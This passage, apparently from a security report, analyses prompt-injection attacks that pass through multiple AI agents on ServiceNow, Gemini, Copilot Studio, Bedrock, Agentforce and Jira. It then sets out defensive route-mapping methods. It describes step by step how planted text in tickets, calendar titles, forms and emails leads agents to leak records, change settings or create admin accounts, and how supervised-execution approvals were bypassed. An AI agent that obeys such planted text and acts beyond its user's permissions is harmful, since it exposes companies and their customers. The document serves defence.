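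AppOmni can reply that ServiceNow intended the individual features but not their combined result. A company sets an ACL on a ticket to keep certain people from learning its contents. Here one of those people learned them by filing another ticket, and no customer would call that intended. ServiceNow also chose the defaults that grouped the agents automatically and made them discoverable when published, and a customer can't weigh the risk of a connection it doesn't know it has made. Both agents in the test were ServiceNow's own, and its protection against this kind of attack was on.

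The strength of that reply depends on how much of Costello's set-up was the default. AppOmni says these attacks succeed only when agents' tools run without supervised execution. The three discovery defaults let one agent reach another, but they don't determine whether a person must approve what the second agent does. According to AppOmni's later article, the record-management agent's tool for creating records was set to require approval. The ticket copy used the tools for reading and updating records instead, and AppOmni doesn't say whether those ran without approval by default. TechRadar's statement that the attack needs a platform left in its default set-up is therefore doubtful. Some administrators may have made their systems vulnerable by turning approvals off, and approvals may have protected others without their knowing.

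ServiceNow regards the behaviour as intended, and on that narrow question it is right, since nobody has identified code that did something its developers didn't mean it to do. But AppOmni is right that information reached someone the customer had barred from seeing it, which matters more to the customer. A company that waits for ServiceNow to patch this behaviour may wait indefinitely. ServiceNow did remove the record-management agent after Costello reported the impersonation flaw, but customers can still build equally powerful agents.

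AppOmni had a commercial interest in the dispute. On the day Costello's research appeared, AppOmni (2025) announced AgentGuard, a product that monitors ServiceNow's agents. The announcement says AgentGuard "prevents prompt-injection attacks" and draws on AppOmni's research. Costello's post also recommends the product.

AppOmni's commercial interest is a reason to be wary of its broader claims, such as Costello's remark that companies which haven't closely examined their settings are "likely already at risk". AppOmni published no survey of customers' settings to support that. Its interest casts less doubt on the experiment, because ServiceNow had the chance to deny the behaviour and instead called it intended. Most of AppOmni's advice, including requiring approval for powerful tools and splitting agents into separate teams, concerns settings that customers can change without buying anything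 from the company.

### How much one demonstration can establish

All of this comes from one researcher's test system. Costello chose the agents, put them in the same channel and wrote the planted text. The post gives only an approximate version of that text. The test shows that the attack can work, but not how often, because AppOmni published no success rate.

That gap matters because the same attack can succeed on one run and fail on the next. ServiceNow warns customers that agents may give different results each time they run the same thing. Xie and colleagues also found large differences between models.

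The models have also changed. In December 2025, ServiceNow's default model for coordinating agents was OpenAI's GPT-4.1. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents release notes* have since reported upgrades to the default models, with GPT-5.4 as an example. A newer model may well ignore Costello's wording, but it could still follow text that an attacker had written and refined against it. The permissions in the table would be the same whichever model read the ticket.

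The evidence for how the attack works is stronger than the evidence for how often it succeeds. Naik and colleagues produced a similar handover in an experiment with different models and a different design. ServiceNow confirmed in its reply that its agents enlist one another as Costello described, but not how readily planted text can make them do so.

No company is publicly known to have suffered this attack. AI Agent Index's *AI Agents*, a profile of ServiceNow's product in a catalogue hosted at MIT, lists AppOmni's work under known incidents but labels it "risk research, not an incident report". When ServiceNow said it had no evidence of exploitation, it was referring to the impersonation flaw, not this attack.

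The lack of known victims is only mildly reassuring, because the attack can leave audit logs that look legitimate. ServiceNow's logs include the names of individual agents, so an investigator who already suspected a particular ticket could probably trace what had happened, but an investigator without that suspicion would have little reason to look.

Independent researchers can't easily test ServiceNow's agents, and the AI Agent Index found no outside testing of them. ServiceNow doesn't offer the agents on its personal developer instances, the free systems outsiders can use to try the platform, and customers need a higher-tier licence to use them. ServiceNow's customers are therefore best able to repeat Costello's test, on their own systems.

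## Checking whether other platforms have the same weakness

Other platforms let agents pass work to one another, so a company that has never used ServiceNow still has to check for this attack. Researchers have published attacks involving products from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Salesforce and Atlassian. Only the attack on Google's Gemini assistant meets all four conditions for a second-order injection. The others lack the planted text, the second agent or both.

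| Case | Can the attacker write where an agent reads? | Does an agent obey the text? | Does a second agent take part? | Does the acting agent have more authority than the attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copilot Studio, Connected Agents | Not tested; the attacker builds an agent | Not tested | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon Bedrock | Not tested; the attacker types into a chat | Yes | Yes | Slightly |
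| Salesforce Agentforce, lead forms | Yes | Yes | None reported | Yes |
| Copilot Studio, customer service agent | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copilot Studio, SharePoint form | Yes | Yes | None reported | Yes |
| Jira tickets | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| ServiceNow, BodySnatcher | Not needed; the attacker poses as an administrator | Not needed | No | Yes |

A "no" describes only what the researchers did, so the platform may still be vulnerable to the full attack. In the Jira case, the attacker didn't need a second agent because the first already had all the necessary tools.

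### Google Gemini: an invitation that opens the windows

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes attacks on the Gemini assistants on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. These are consumer products, but like many business systems they have an orchestrator that plans how to meet the user's request and gives the parts to specialized agents. Gemini's agents handle the calendar, email, files and home devices.

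Google had put two limits on these agents to stop them from setting one another off. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, and each agent worked in a private context, returning nothing to the orchestrator except its output. The attack worked within both limits:

1. The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation whose title contains the planted text. This takes only the victim's email address. With the calendar settings that the researchers think most people keep, the invitation appears without the victim accepting it.
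2. The victim asks Gemini about upcoming events. The calendar agent fetches them and returns the titles to the orchestrator, as it should.
3. The planted text is now part of what the orchestrator is working from. It tells the orchestrator to wait until the user types an ordinary word such as "thanks", and then to use the home agent.
4. The victim thanks Gemini. The orchestrator starts the home agent, which opens the windows, switches on the boiler or turns on the lights.

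The weak point was the calendar agent's output, which has to reach the orchestrator for the agent to be useful. In the *OMNI-LEAK* experiment, the instruction to email Social Security numbers also reached the orchestrator through an agent's output. The calendar agent, though, may not have obeyed any instruction. It only had to repeat a meeting title, which the orchestrator then acted on. A company that tests whether its agents follow planted text should therefore include the orchestrator, even if the orchestrator never opens a record itself.

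Nassi and colleagues separate this from attacks that need only one agent. Another invitation made the calendar agent delete an event, which it could do with its own tools. The calendar agent had no tool for opening windows, so that attack needed the home agent. On Android phones, the researchers also used an agent that opens other apps to stream video of the victim over Zoom and to send data to an outside server through the web browser. Those attacks used the apps' permissions, which went well beyond those of Gemini's own agents.

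The researchers reported all this to Google in February 2025. In a statement that June, Google listed three kinds of change:

- more requests for the user's confirmation before sensitive actions;
- stricter handling of web links;
- classifiers that look for injected instructions.

Google said it had deployed these changes to all users before the research became public. None of them removes the path from the calendar agent through the orchestrator to the home agent. Classifiers are meant to catch the text at the start of the path, and a confirmation lets the user stop the action at the end. Removing the path would also stop Gemini from doing any legitimate job that needs two agents, such as reading a meeting's time and turning on the heating before it.

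It is uncertain how much the changes help. Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical, and estimated that countermeasures could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. Both ratings come from a scheme that scores likelihood and harm. The researchers demonstrated the attacks on their own accounts, against assistants that used models Google has since replaced. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had filmed the attacks working on its live product.

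### Copilot Studio: open reach without planted text

Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets employees build agents without writing much code. In 2025 Microsoft added a feature called Connected Agents, which lets one agent use another's tools and knowledge. Zenity Labs' post *Connected Agents* describes how an attacker could abuse the feature. The post recommends agent-monitoring software that Zenity sells.

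In Zenity's scenario, a company builds a customer support agent that can send email. The email tool uses the owner's mailbox, because customers expect messages from the official support address. The agent has Connected Agents on by default, so other agents can use it. An attacker with access to the company's environment (the workspace where it builds and governs agents) creates a new agent, connects it to the support agent and sends email in the company's name. Zenity suggests the attacker could be an employee about to leave.

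Here the attacker writes the new agent's instructions, so the attack needs no planted text and no legitimate agent that misreads a record. This is the malicious insider's agent from the first section. The case still matters for second-order injection because it shows how easily one agent in Copilot Studio can gain access to another's authority.

According to Microsoft's *Connect to an existing Copilot Studio agent*, any agent can by default connect to another in the same environment, provided the other agent is published and the person making the connection owns it or has access to it through sharing. Exposure therefore depends on how freely employees share their agents. Microsoft (2026) puts sharing with the whole organisation or with broad groups first in a list of ten common mistakes it sees in customers' agents, so the access requirement may exclude few people in practice.

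In ServiceNow, deploying two agents to the same chat channel was enough to let one enlist the other. Copilot Studio makes an agent available by default, but a person has to add it to another agent by hand before an attacker could use the connection. The orchestrator then chooses when to call the added agent, using a description that the person can edit.

The connection to look for is between an agent that reads strangers' text and an agent with valuable tools. Zenity's screenshots include such a pair, in which a "Public Faced Agent" calls an "Important Sales Assistant", but Zenity didn't try planted text on them. Planted text would only have to get the public agent to use a connection it already had. Unless the maker unchecks a box in the settings, the public agent would also pass on the conversation history, so the planted text could reach the second agent along with the task.

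It is less clear whose permissions would then apply. In its 2026 post, Microsoft says that tools in Copilot Studio use the end user's credentials by default, and that a maker who switches to their own credentials gets a warning. But a few lines earlier, it says that the maker's credentials are the default for certain tools. An administrator therefore has to check each tool.

Whose credentials an agent's tools use affects who can trigger the attack. Costello's attack on ServiceNow worked only when the user invoking the agent could open the restricted ticket. If a Copilot Studio tool runs with its maker's credentials, everyone who uses the agent gets the maker's permissions, and a request from the most junior employee would be enough to trigger the attack. Microsoft describes this set-up as a path for privilege escalation.

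Some press coverage went further than the evidence. Cyber Security News' *Hackers Exploit Copilot Studio's New Connected Agents Feature* reported that attackers were already using the feature, and Digital Watch's *Hackers abuse new AI agent connections* made a similar claim. Both cite Zenity, whose post contains a proof of concept but no named victim. Underhill's (2025) *Copilot Studio Feature Enables Silent AI Backdoors* more accurately reported that researchers had demonstrated the abuse.

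The feature is likely to spread. Microsoft's *New and improved* (2026) announced in March that multi-agent systems in Copilot Studio were generally available. Microsoft's documentation that spring still described connections between agents as allowed by default, though a maker can turn them off for each agent. Kovacs's *Microsoft Targets Rogue AI Agents With Dynamic Permissions, Risk Scoring* (2026) reported in October that Microsoft was adding controls that give agents access for one task at a time and tighten it as an agent's risk score rises. These controls could reduce the access an attacker gains through an agent, but they would leave the connections in place.

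### Amazon Bedrock: a chat user who reaches the agents behind the chatbot

Amazon Bedrock is a service for building AI applications, including teams of agents. In these teams, a supervisor agent divides the work among collaborators, which are agents the developer has assigned to it. Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* tested whether someone using a chatbot built this way could get the supervisor to pass instructions of their choice to a particular collaborator. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection for AI systems.

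The target was a sample application that Amazon publishes for teaching. It has one supervisor and three collaborators that forecast energy use, advise on solar panels and manage peak demand. The attack had four stages.

1. Find out how the application routes requests. In one mode the supervisor handles everything. In the other, a router sends simple requests straight to a collaborator. Unit 42 wrote a message that produced a different reply in each mode.
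2. Find the collaborators. The supervisor's instructions forbade it to reveal them, so Unit 42 asked in general terms what kinds of help were available. The answers were enough to work out what each collaborator did.
3. Deliver instructions to one of them. Unit 42 told the supervisor which collaborator should get the message and that it must not reword it. In the routing mode, Unit 42 wrote the request so that it clearly belonged to the chosen collaborator.
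4. Make the collaborator act on them. Unit 42 got one collaborator to describe its own instructions and another to describe its tools. It also had the solar panel agent file a false support ticket that asked for a refund and free credits.

The set-up favoured the attacker. Unit 42 used Amazon's standard prompts unchanged and left off both the pre-processing step that checks requests before the agents see them and Bedrock Guardrails, a filter for inputs and outputs. The Guardrail for prompt attacks stopped every attack in the study when Unit 42 turned it on. Unit 42 also found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself. That result is more believable because it comes from a company that sells a competing product and had little reason to play it up.

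Still, the Guardrail was tested on messages that Unit 42 had already written, not on new ones designed to get past it. Those messages also came from a user in a chat, so a company that relies on the Guardrail should check that it also examines the records its agents fetch.

Bedrock meets the third condition by design, because a supervisor exists to pass on work. It meets the fourth only weakly. The attacker was a legitimate user of the chatbot, and the ticket tool was meant for such users, though only for solar panel problems that the agent couldn't solve. The tool's log shows that the false ticket went in with the attacker's exact wording, but it doesn't show that anyone paid the refund. Still, the ticket is now a record in the company's system, written by the company's own agent, and the next agent to read it may have more permissions.

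Someone who plants text in a record would find the first two stages difficult, because both depend on reading the chatbot's replies. Costello got around this problem on ServiceNow by planting a request for any agent that could do the job.

### Customer records and tickets: planted text that needs only one agent

Attacks on sales and support systems begin as the wholesale firm's case did, with a stranger's text in a business record. In the published attacks, a single agent both reads the text and can send data to the attacker. These attacks differ mainly in how the data reaches the attacker.

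Noma Security, another firm in this market, found an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce that it called ForcedLeak. According to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025), the attacker hides instructions in the description field of Web-to-Lead, a public form that turns an enquiry into a sales lead. The field holds about 42,000 characters. The instructions take effect when an employee asks the agent about the lead. Willison's *ForcedLeak* explains that they make the agent look up the email addresses of the company's leads and end its answer with an image. The image's web address contains those email addresses, so loading the image sends them to the attacker's server.

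Salesforce restricted where such images could come from, but its list of permitted sites included a domain whose registration had lapsed, and an attacker could have taken it over. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce secured the domain again and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses. A spokesperson told Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, that the patches stop agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. This blocks the route Noma used to send data out, but an agent could still obey instructions in a lead and do harm with its other tools.

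In the Copilot Studio case, the attacker got data out by email. Microsoft had promoted a customer service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey built with Microsoft's software, and Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack on a replica of that agent. The replica watched an inbox. So that it could forward each request to the right person, Zenity Labs gave it a file showing which employee handled each customer and a tool for fetching records from Salesforce. The attacker's first email got the agent to name its files and tools. A second made it send back the whole file, and a third made it send dozens of customer records.

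No employee took part. Every incoming email started the agent, which used the Salesforce connection its builder had given it, so the attacker didn't have to wait for a user, privileged or not, to invoke the agent. The same would be true of a multi-agent system that starts work when a message arrives. Zenity advises builders to specify which addresses can trigger such an agent, but this helps an internal service more than a customer service desk, which has to accept email from strangers.

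Microsoft rated the problem critical, fixed it in April 2025 and paid Zenity $8,000. Based on its own tests, Zenity believes the fix was mainly a classifier that blocks injected instructions, and expects other wordings to get through. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), an independent commentary, agrees that attackers can find new wordings. Its writer is openly suspicious of security firms' reports but took this one seriously because Microsoft had.

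The Jira case most resembles Costello's. Jira Service Management is Atlassian's help-desk product, and Atlassian offers a server that gives AI models access to it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025) demonstrates an attack in which an outsider files a ticket containing planted instructions. When a support engineer uses a Claude model to process the ticket, the model follows the instructions with the engineer's permissions, fetches internal data and writes it into the ticket, where the outsider can read it.

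An outsider can get the same result as in the ServiceNow demonstration with a single agent, as long as it can read internal data and write to tickets. The researchers at Cato Networks, which sells a control for this, suggest blocking or flagging calls to tools that create or edit records. On ServiceNow, a block that covered only the categorising agent's tools would not have stopped the attack, because the record-management agent did the copying.

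Waizel and colleagues also describe a scenario that they didn't test. Text planted in a partner's request makes the model comment on every open Jira issue with a link to a malicious page, and an employee later clicks the link. The same comments could carry instructions for other agents that read those issues, even if no one had connected those agents to the model. Atlassian has warned its customers that prompt injection is a risk when they connect AI models to its products in this way.

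The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* reports that Zenity also attacked Salesforce's Einstein assistant, and the coding tool Cursor when it was connected to Jira. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes two more attacks, both through forms, that Capsule Security published in April 2026. In one, text in a public Salesforce lead form made Agentforce email out data about other leads. In the other, text in a form on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, made a Copilot Studio agent email customer data to the attacker. Neither description mentions a second agent.

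OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes vulnerabilities that Capsule discovered, although its title suggests real thefts. Security Boulevard and the OECD treat the Microsoft flaw as fixed by the January 2026 patch, but Claw Times says the patch didn't fully stop data from leaving. Claw Times also reports, citing VentureBeat, that Salesforce now requires a person's confirmation by default before an agent takes actions by email. If so, Salesforce has gone further than it did after ForcedLeak, because confirmation doesn't depend on recognising the attacker's wording or address.

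### BodySnatcher: a false identity with an agent to use it

BodySnatcher is AppOmni's name for the ServiceNow impersonation flaw (CVE-2025-12420). It lets an attacker impersonate an administrator and give orders to an agent without planting any text.

People can use ServiceNow's chatbot through outside services such as Slack. The outside service sends a secret to prove that it may connect, and ServiceNow then matches the person using it to a ServiceNow account. The connections that ServiceNow had added for AI agents used the same secret for every customer, so anyone who learned it could use it on all customers' systems. They also matched people to accounts by email address alone. AppOmni found that an outsider with the secret and an administrator's email address could talk to the chatbot as that administrator.

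It was an authentication flaw because a proper check of who was connecting would have stopped the attack, however powerful the agents were. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the official record, also describes it as letting an outsider impersonate a user, but classifies it under "execution with unnecessary privileges", which describes the agent's part in the attack better than the cause.

AppOmni considers the false identity fairly harmless on its own. An attacker could have posed as the administrator and messaged the company's support staff to ask for, for example, a new contractor account. But the staff would have had to believe the message and act on it, and the attacker would never have seen a reply, because replies went to a fixed address elsewhere.

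With agents, an attacker no longer needed to fool a person. Costello discovered an internal chatbot routine that could run any active agent, including agents that nobody had deployed to a chat channel. The attacker used it to send the record-management agent one message, with instructions to create a user and give that user the admin role. Assigning the role required the new user's ID, which the attacker couldn't see, but the agent had just created the user and could fill in the ID itself. The attacker then set a password through the ordinary "forgot password" page and logged in.

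The agent's tool for creating records was under supervised execution, so the agent asked for confirmation before each of the two changes. The attacker couldn't see those questions either, but only had to wait eight to ten seconds each time and send a message telling the agent to proceed. ServiceNow accepted the approval because it appeared to come from the administrator. Supervised execution didn't stop the attack because the attacker could make and approve requests under the same false identity. In a second-order injection, the agent would ask the real user who invoked it, so supervised execution is more likely to work.

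ServiceNow fixed the systems it hosts and supplied updates for customers who run their own. As of January 2026, the US cyber agency CISA listed no known exploitation.

### How the platforms compare

In the table below, "default reach" means which agents can get work from which others before anyone changes the settings. Studies that used only one agent don't show the platform's default reach.

| Platform and case | Entry point | Default reach between agents | Identity used | Present status |
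|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini | Title of a calendar invitation | The orchestrator can start any agent; agents can't start one another | The victim's account | Google added confirmations, link checks and classifiers in 2025 |
| Copilot Studio, Connected Agents | An agent that the attacker builds | Agents accept connections from others in the environment, if the maker has access to both | The owner's mailbox | On by default in spring 2026; makers can turn it off |
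| Copilot Studio, customer service agent | Email to a monitored inbox | One agent only | The builder's Salesforce connection | Microsoft blocked the tested attack in April 2025; other wordings may work |
| Copilot Studio, SharePoint form | Form field | One agent reported | Not reported | Patched in January 2026; reports conflict on how well |
| Amazon Bedrock | Chat message | The supervisor can call the collaborators its developer assigned | A legitimate chat user | No flaw in Bedrock; the Guardrail stops the tested attacks if it is on |
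| Salesforce Agentforce | Public lead form | One agent reported | In ForcedLeak, the employee who asks about the lead | Trusted addresses enforced since 2025; confirmation reportedly the default for email actions since April 2026 |
| Jira with Atlassian's MCP server | Support ticket | One agent only | The support engineer | Atlassian warns customers of the risk |
| ServiceNow, BodySnatcher | Chatbot connection for outside services | Not needed; the attacker called the agent directly | The impersonated administrator | Fixed on hosted systems in October 2025; other customers must install the update |

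## Listing the routes from planted text to privileged action

Two companies can run the same platform with the same defaults and face very different risks if, for example, one accepts tickets only from its own staff and the other takes them from a public web form. To assess its own risk, a company has to list its routes from planted text to harmful action, in four steps.

1. List every field that each agent reads, and everyone who can write to it. At the wholesale firm, the text in a ticket's description can come from a customer using the web form, a support employee, or an agent that updates tickets.
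2. List which agents can pass work to which others, whether by a direct call, through an orchestrator or through agent discovery.
3. List each agent's tools and the records each tool can reach.
4. Trace every route from a writer in step 1 to a tool in step 3.

The agent that reads the planted text usually has no powerful tools, so starting the list with those tools keeps attention on other agents.

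It helps to note who can read each field as well as who can write to it, because a route can end in a leak. In AppOmni's test, the attacker got the restricted text by opening a ticket. Each call also returns text to the caller, which is how the planted text reached the orchestrator in the Gemini attack, so the orchestrator belongs on the list with the other agents.

For each tool, the list should show which values the agent chooses and what the software checks before it acts, because the tool's name isn't enough to show what planted text could do with it. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026), which presents a program for analysing agents' code, compares three tools that run the same kind of command. The agent's input affects the command in two of them, but the third tool's code replaces that input with a fixed value, so planted text can't change the command.

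### Drawing the routes as a graph

Together the lists make a directed graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows. The points are writers, fields, agents and tools. An arrow runs from one to another wherever text or a request can travel. The attack on the wholesale firm is one path through the graph:

customer → ticket description → summarising agent → accounts agent → change a delivery address

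A route is dangerous if it ends in an action that the writer at its start may not take. Let P(w) be the set of actions that a writer w may take without any agent's help, and R(w) the set of actions at the ends of all paths that start from w. The dangerous actions are those in R(w) but not in P(w). For example, a customer may change only their own delivery address, but the accounts agent can change anyone's, so the dangerous actions are changes to everyone else's. An inventory that recorded only "edit account" would put the same entry in both sets and show no danger.

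Security teams already draw graphs like this for user accounts. In Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and computers on a company network, tools such as BloodHound trace how an attacker could get from an ordinary account to full control of the network. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) calls this kind of analysis standard practice. But a graph of permissions alone would leave out the arrows that matter most here, because the customer is linked to the accounts agent only by a piece of text, not by a permission.

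It helps to mark which arrows carry text and which are calls. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends recording both paths because copying content to another agent is a different operation from taking control of what an agent does. The two also need different fixes. For example, turning off agent discovery removes a call but leaves in place any text that two agents can both read.

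Comparing permissions for every writer takes time, and a cruder rule can narrow the search. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) label each tool by what it touches, what it does and how sensitive the action is. Their software builds the graph while the agents run. One of its rules blocks any path from an unfiltered outside source to a tool that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity. In their example, an agent reads a text message containing an instruction to have the settings agent uninstall an app, and the software blocks the uninstall.

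The same rule, if applied to an inventory, would flag customers' requests to change their own addresses, so somebody would still have to compare permissions on the routes it found. It would also depend on accurate labels. If an administrator labelled the ticket table as internal and trusted, the rule would not flag any route that starts there.

The graph shows which routes are open, but not how likely an attack along them is to succeed. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) put a forged approval in a document that one agent retrieved and summarised. A second agent had to approve each task before a third carried it out. The test included 24 unsafe tasks, each run three times. With all other checks turned off, the approving agent still blocked every unsafe task because it found the forgery suspicious, but it also rejected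 59% of the legitimate tasks. The test covered only one model and one kind of forgery, so it would be rash to cross a route off the list because of this result.

### Twelve agents, in one team or four

Suppose a company puts twelve agents in one team, where any agent can call any other. That makes 12 × 11 = 132 ordered pairs of caller and recipient. Five of the agents read text from outsiders, three others have tools that edit customer records or send email, and the remaining four do neither. So 15 of the pairs (5 × 3) are direct routes from an agent that reads outsiders' text to an agent that can do harm with it.

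Blocking those fifteen calls individually wouldn't help much. A reading agent could still send the request through any of the four remaining agents, so all fifteen pairs would still have a route.

Dividing the agents into four teams of three removes more pairs. Each agent can call only the two others in its team, which leaves 12 × 2 = 24 pairs. The number of dangerous pairs depends on which agents share a team.

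| Team | Agents that read outsiders' text | Agents with write or email tools | Other agents | Direct routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Only team 1 contains both kinds, so one direct route remains. If the same twelve agents were grouped carelessly into four teams, there could be up to five. A company could eliminate direct routes by putting all three powerful agents in their own team. But any job in which an outsider's message should lead to an action, such as a customer's request to change an address, would then need a person between the agent that reads the message and the agent that acts on it.

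### How a shared record reconnects the teams

AppOmni recommends separate teams, which it says will stop harmless agents from communicating with powerful ones. It adds that some risk remains, because an attacker can still misuse whatever tools the team has. Another problem is that agents in different teams can communicate through a record. Suppose the wholesale firm has put its summarising agent in team 2 and its accounts agent in team 4.

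1. A customer files a ticket with planted text in it.
2. The summarising agent writes a summary, which repeats the planted instruction as if it were an outstanding request. It saves the summary in the notes on the customer's account.
3. A week later, an employee asks the accounts agent to deal with anything outstanding on that account.
4. The accounts agent reads the notes and changes another customer's address.

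Neither agent called the other, so a list of calls shows no link between them. The count above also excludes saving a note, because it is such a minor power. If all five reading agents can write to the account notes and all three powerful agents read them, all fifteen pairs have a route again. The notes also look safer than the ticket, because the company's own agent wrote them.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested a more ambitious version of this. Each person in a simulated workplace or social group had an assistant with a private memory and no contact with the other assistants. People only exchanged documents and asked their assistants to read or write them. In the larger simulations, text planted in a single document spread to 60–80% of the assistants, in chains of up to eight hand-overs.

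Those figures reflect a large advantage for the attacker. The planted text told each assistant to send new documents to a service the attacker ran, which put a fresh copy of the attack into each one. When assistants had to pass the text on without that service, they summarised, paraphrased or dropped parts of it, and it got weaker at every hand-over. A company that stops its agents from contacting unknown websites should therefore expect a rate well below 60%. But the route between the firm's two teams needs only one hand-over, and a false request can survive one summary.

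The tests by Xie and colleagues are closer to that case, although they followed one agent across two sessions rather than two agents in different teams. Across all their cases, planted text got into storage, came back in a later session and had its intended effect 41.9% of the time. It didn't have to survive word for word. Text stored where the agent loaded it at the start of every session always came back, while text the agent had to search for came back about half the time. By that measure, planted text is more dangerous in notes that the accounts agent opens for every task than in an archive it seldom searches.

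After one store is closed, harmful instructions may still spread through another. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with agents whose system messages had given them harmful goals. When the researchers turned off the agents' memory feature, some agents passed the goals on through shared files.

The graph shows these routes only if it includes arrows from agents back to the fields they can write to. To trace the routes, an analyst picks one kind of writer, such as customers, and marks every field they can write to. The analyst then marks every agent that reads a marked field, every agent that a marked agent can call or answer, and every field that a marked agent can write to, and repeats these steps until there is nothing new to mark. Each marked agent with a tool that exceeds the writer's permissions is the end of a dangerous route. The analyst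 should then start again with the next kind of writer, since an employee can write to more fields than a customer but is also allowed to do more.

### What goes missing from the list

Fields filled from web forms or email are easy to overlook. A form or mail gateway writes the record, so the database may show a service account as its creator, and a search for outsiders with write access finds nobody. The list needs to include the person who typed the text. Ordinary automation can also hide the writer. For example, a script that copies ticket descriptions into account notes belongs in the graph as an arrow, even though it doesn't involve AI.

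Automatic triggers complete a route without a user invoking the agent. On ServiceNow, a scheduled trigger processes ten records at a time by default. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes attacks on agents that regularly check a stored task list. An agent that has read planted text copies some of it into the list, then reads it again at the next scheduled check. If the agent then posts in a shared channel, other agents may pick up the text there, even if it doesn't name them. Each trigger therefore needs an entry recording what starts it and which account it uses.

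Agents built by staff may never have been through a review. Microsoft gives the example of a support employee who builds a help-desk agent, connects it to a customer database and decides it doesn't need a login. It says security teams rarely get any signal when this happens. The list should also include agents whose owners have left the company and agents that nobody uses any more, because others can still call an unused agent while it remains published.

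Routes through external agents, such as a supplier's ordering agent, are harder to list because the company can see that a connection exists but usually not what the other agent reads or who can write to it. A cautious company treats everything an external agent sends as untrusted text and everything sent to it as having left the company.

### What platform inventories and scanning tools can show

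On ServiceNow, much of steps 2 and 3 can be done by reading tables. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* lists the tables that hold agents, teams, team members, triggers and each agent's tools. A read-only role gives access to all of them. Another table records which tools the agents have run over the past 13 months, so it can reveal a route that isn't obvious from the settings.

Microsoft has several inventories of agents, and none is complete. The widest is in its Defender security software, which Microsoft says covers its own agent platforms, some other companies' clouds, and agents it finds on employees' computers. The most useful part for tracing routes is a table called AgentsInfo, which lists only agents registered with Agent 365, Microsoft's service for managing agents. According to Microsoft's description, the table has columns for each agent's connected agents, tools, data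 sources, triggers and permissions, but none for who can write to those data sources. A company has to find that out for itself to tell where a dangerous route begins.

For agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft offers a more detailed list, which shows whether each connection uses the maker's account or the user's. It leaves out older bots, unpublished changes and most of an agent's knowledge sources. If an agent has more than 200 items of one type, such as connections, the list shows a random 200 of them. Microsoft's *Power Platform inventory* includes unpublished agents and shows what triggers each automated workflow, but it excludes Microsoft's own ready-made agents and those from other vendors. The totals on these pages will differ, and an agent that appears on only one of them is worth investigating.

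When Zenity Labs, which sells an inventory product, examined Connected Agents, an agent's owner couldn't see in Copilot Studio which other agents had connected to it. Calls from those agents didn't appear in the agent's activity log either. Microsoft has since added a map that shows a selected agent's connections to others. According to Microsoft's guide, the map includes agents built on Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, and counts those that nobody manages through Agent 365. A single-agent view, still in preview, shows the agent's users and tools but not yet its knowledge sources, where planted text would be.

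Scanning tools from outside companies also try to trace these routes. Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, introduced toxic flow analysis, which builds a graph of the order in which an agent might use its tools. It labels each tool by how far to trust it, how sensitive it is and whether it could send data out, then scores the dangerous sequences. Software has an advantage here because an agent may combine its tools in any way. An agent on ServiceNow can have up to 20 tools by default, which allows more than a million combinations.

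The first version scanned tools connected to applications on a user's own computer, such as the coding program Cursor, a very different setting from a help desk with twelve agents. *Toxic flow analysis for AI*, an entry in the software consultancy Thoughtworks' guide to new techniques, described the method as still in its early stages. In a newer version of the entry, Thoughtworks calls it a primary technique and strongly encourages teams to use it. However, labels such as "untrusted" apply to tools, so a company still has to work out what each writer may do.

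### Ranking the routes

A large company may find more routes than it can close at once. It can rank them by how much harm the last step could do and how easily an attacker could plant text that reaches it. Harm is greatest when nobody can undo the action, as when data leaves the company or the attacker gains an administrator account they can use to return. Planting is easiest where strangers can write to a field that an agent reads automatically. It is harder where the attacker needs an employee's account or the planted text has to survive being summarized.

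The table ranks five routes that the wholesale firm might find, with each question scored from 1 to 3.

| Rank | Route | Harm | Ease of planting | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Incoming email → sorting agent, which starts automatically → email agent → customer list sent to the attacker | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | Web form → summarising agent → accounts agent → another customer's address changed | 2 | 3 | 6 |
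| 3 | Web form → summarising agent → account notes → accounts agent in another team → another customer's address changed | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | Employee request form → IT help agent → access agent → admin role granted | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | Web form → summarising agent → ticket-updating agent → ticket's priority raised | 1 | 3 | 3 |

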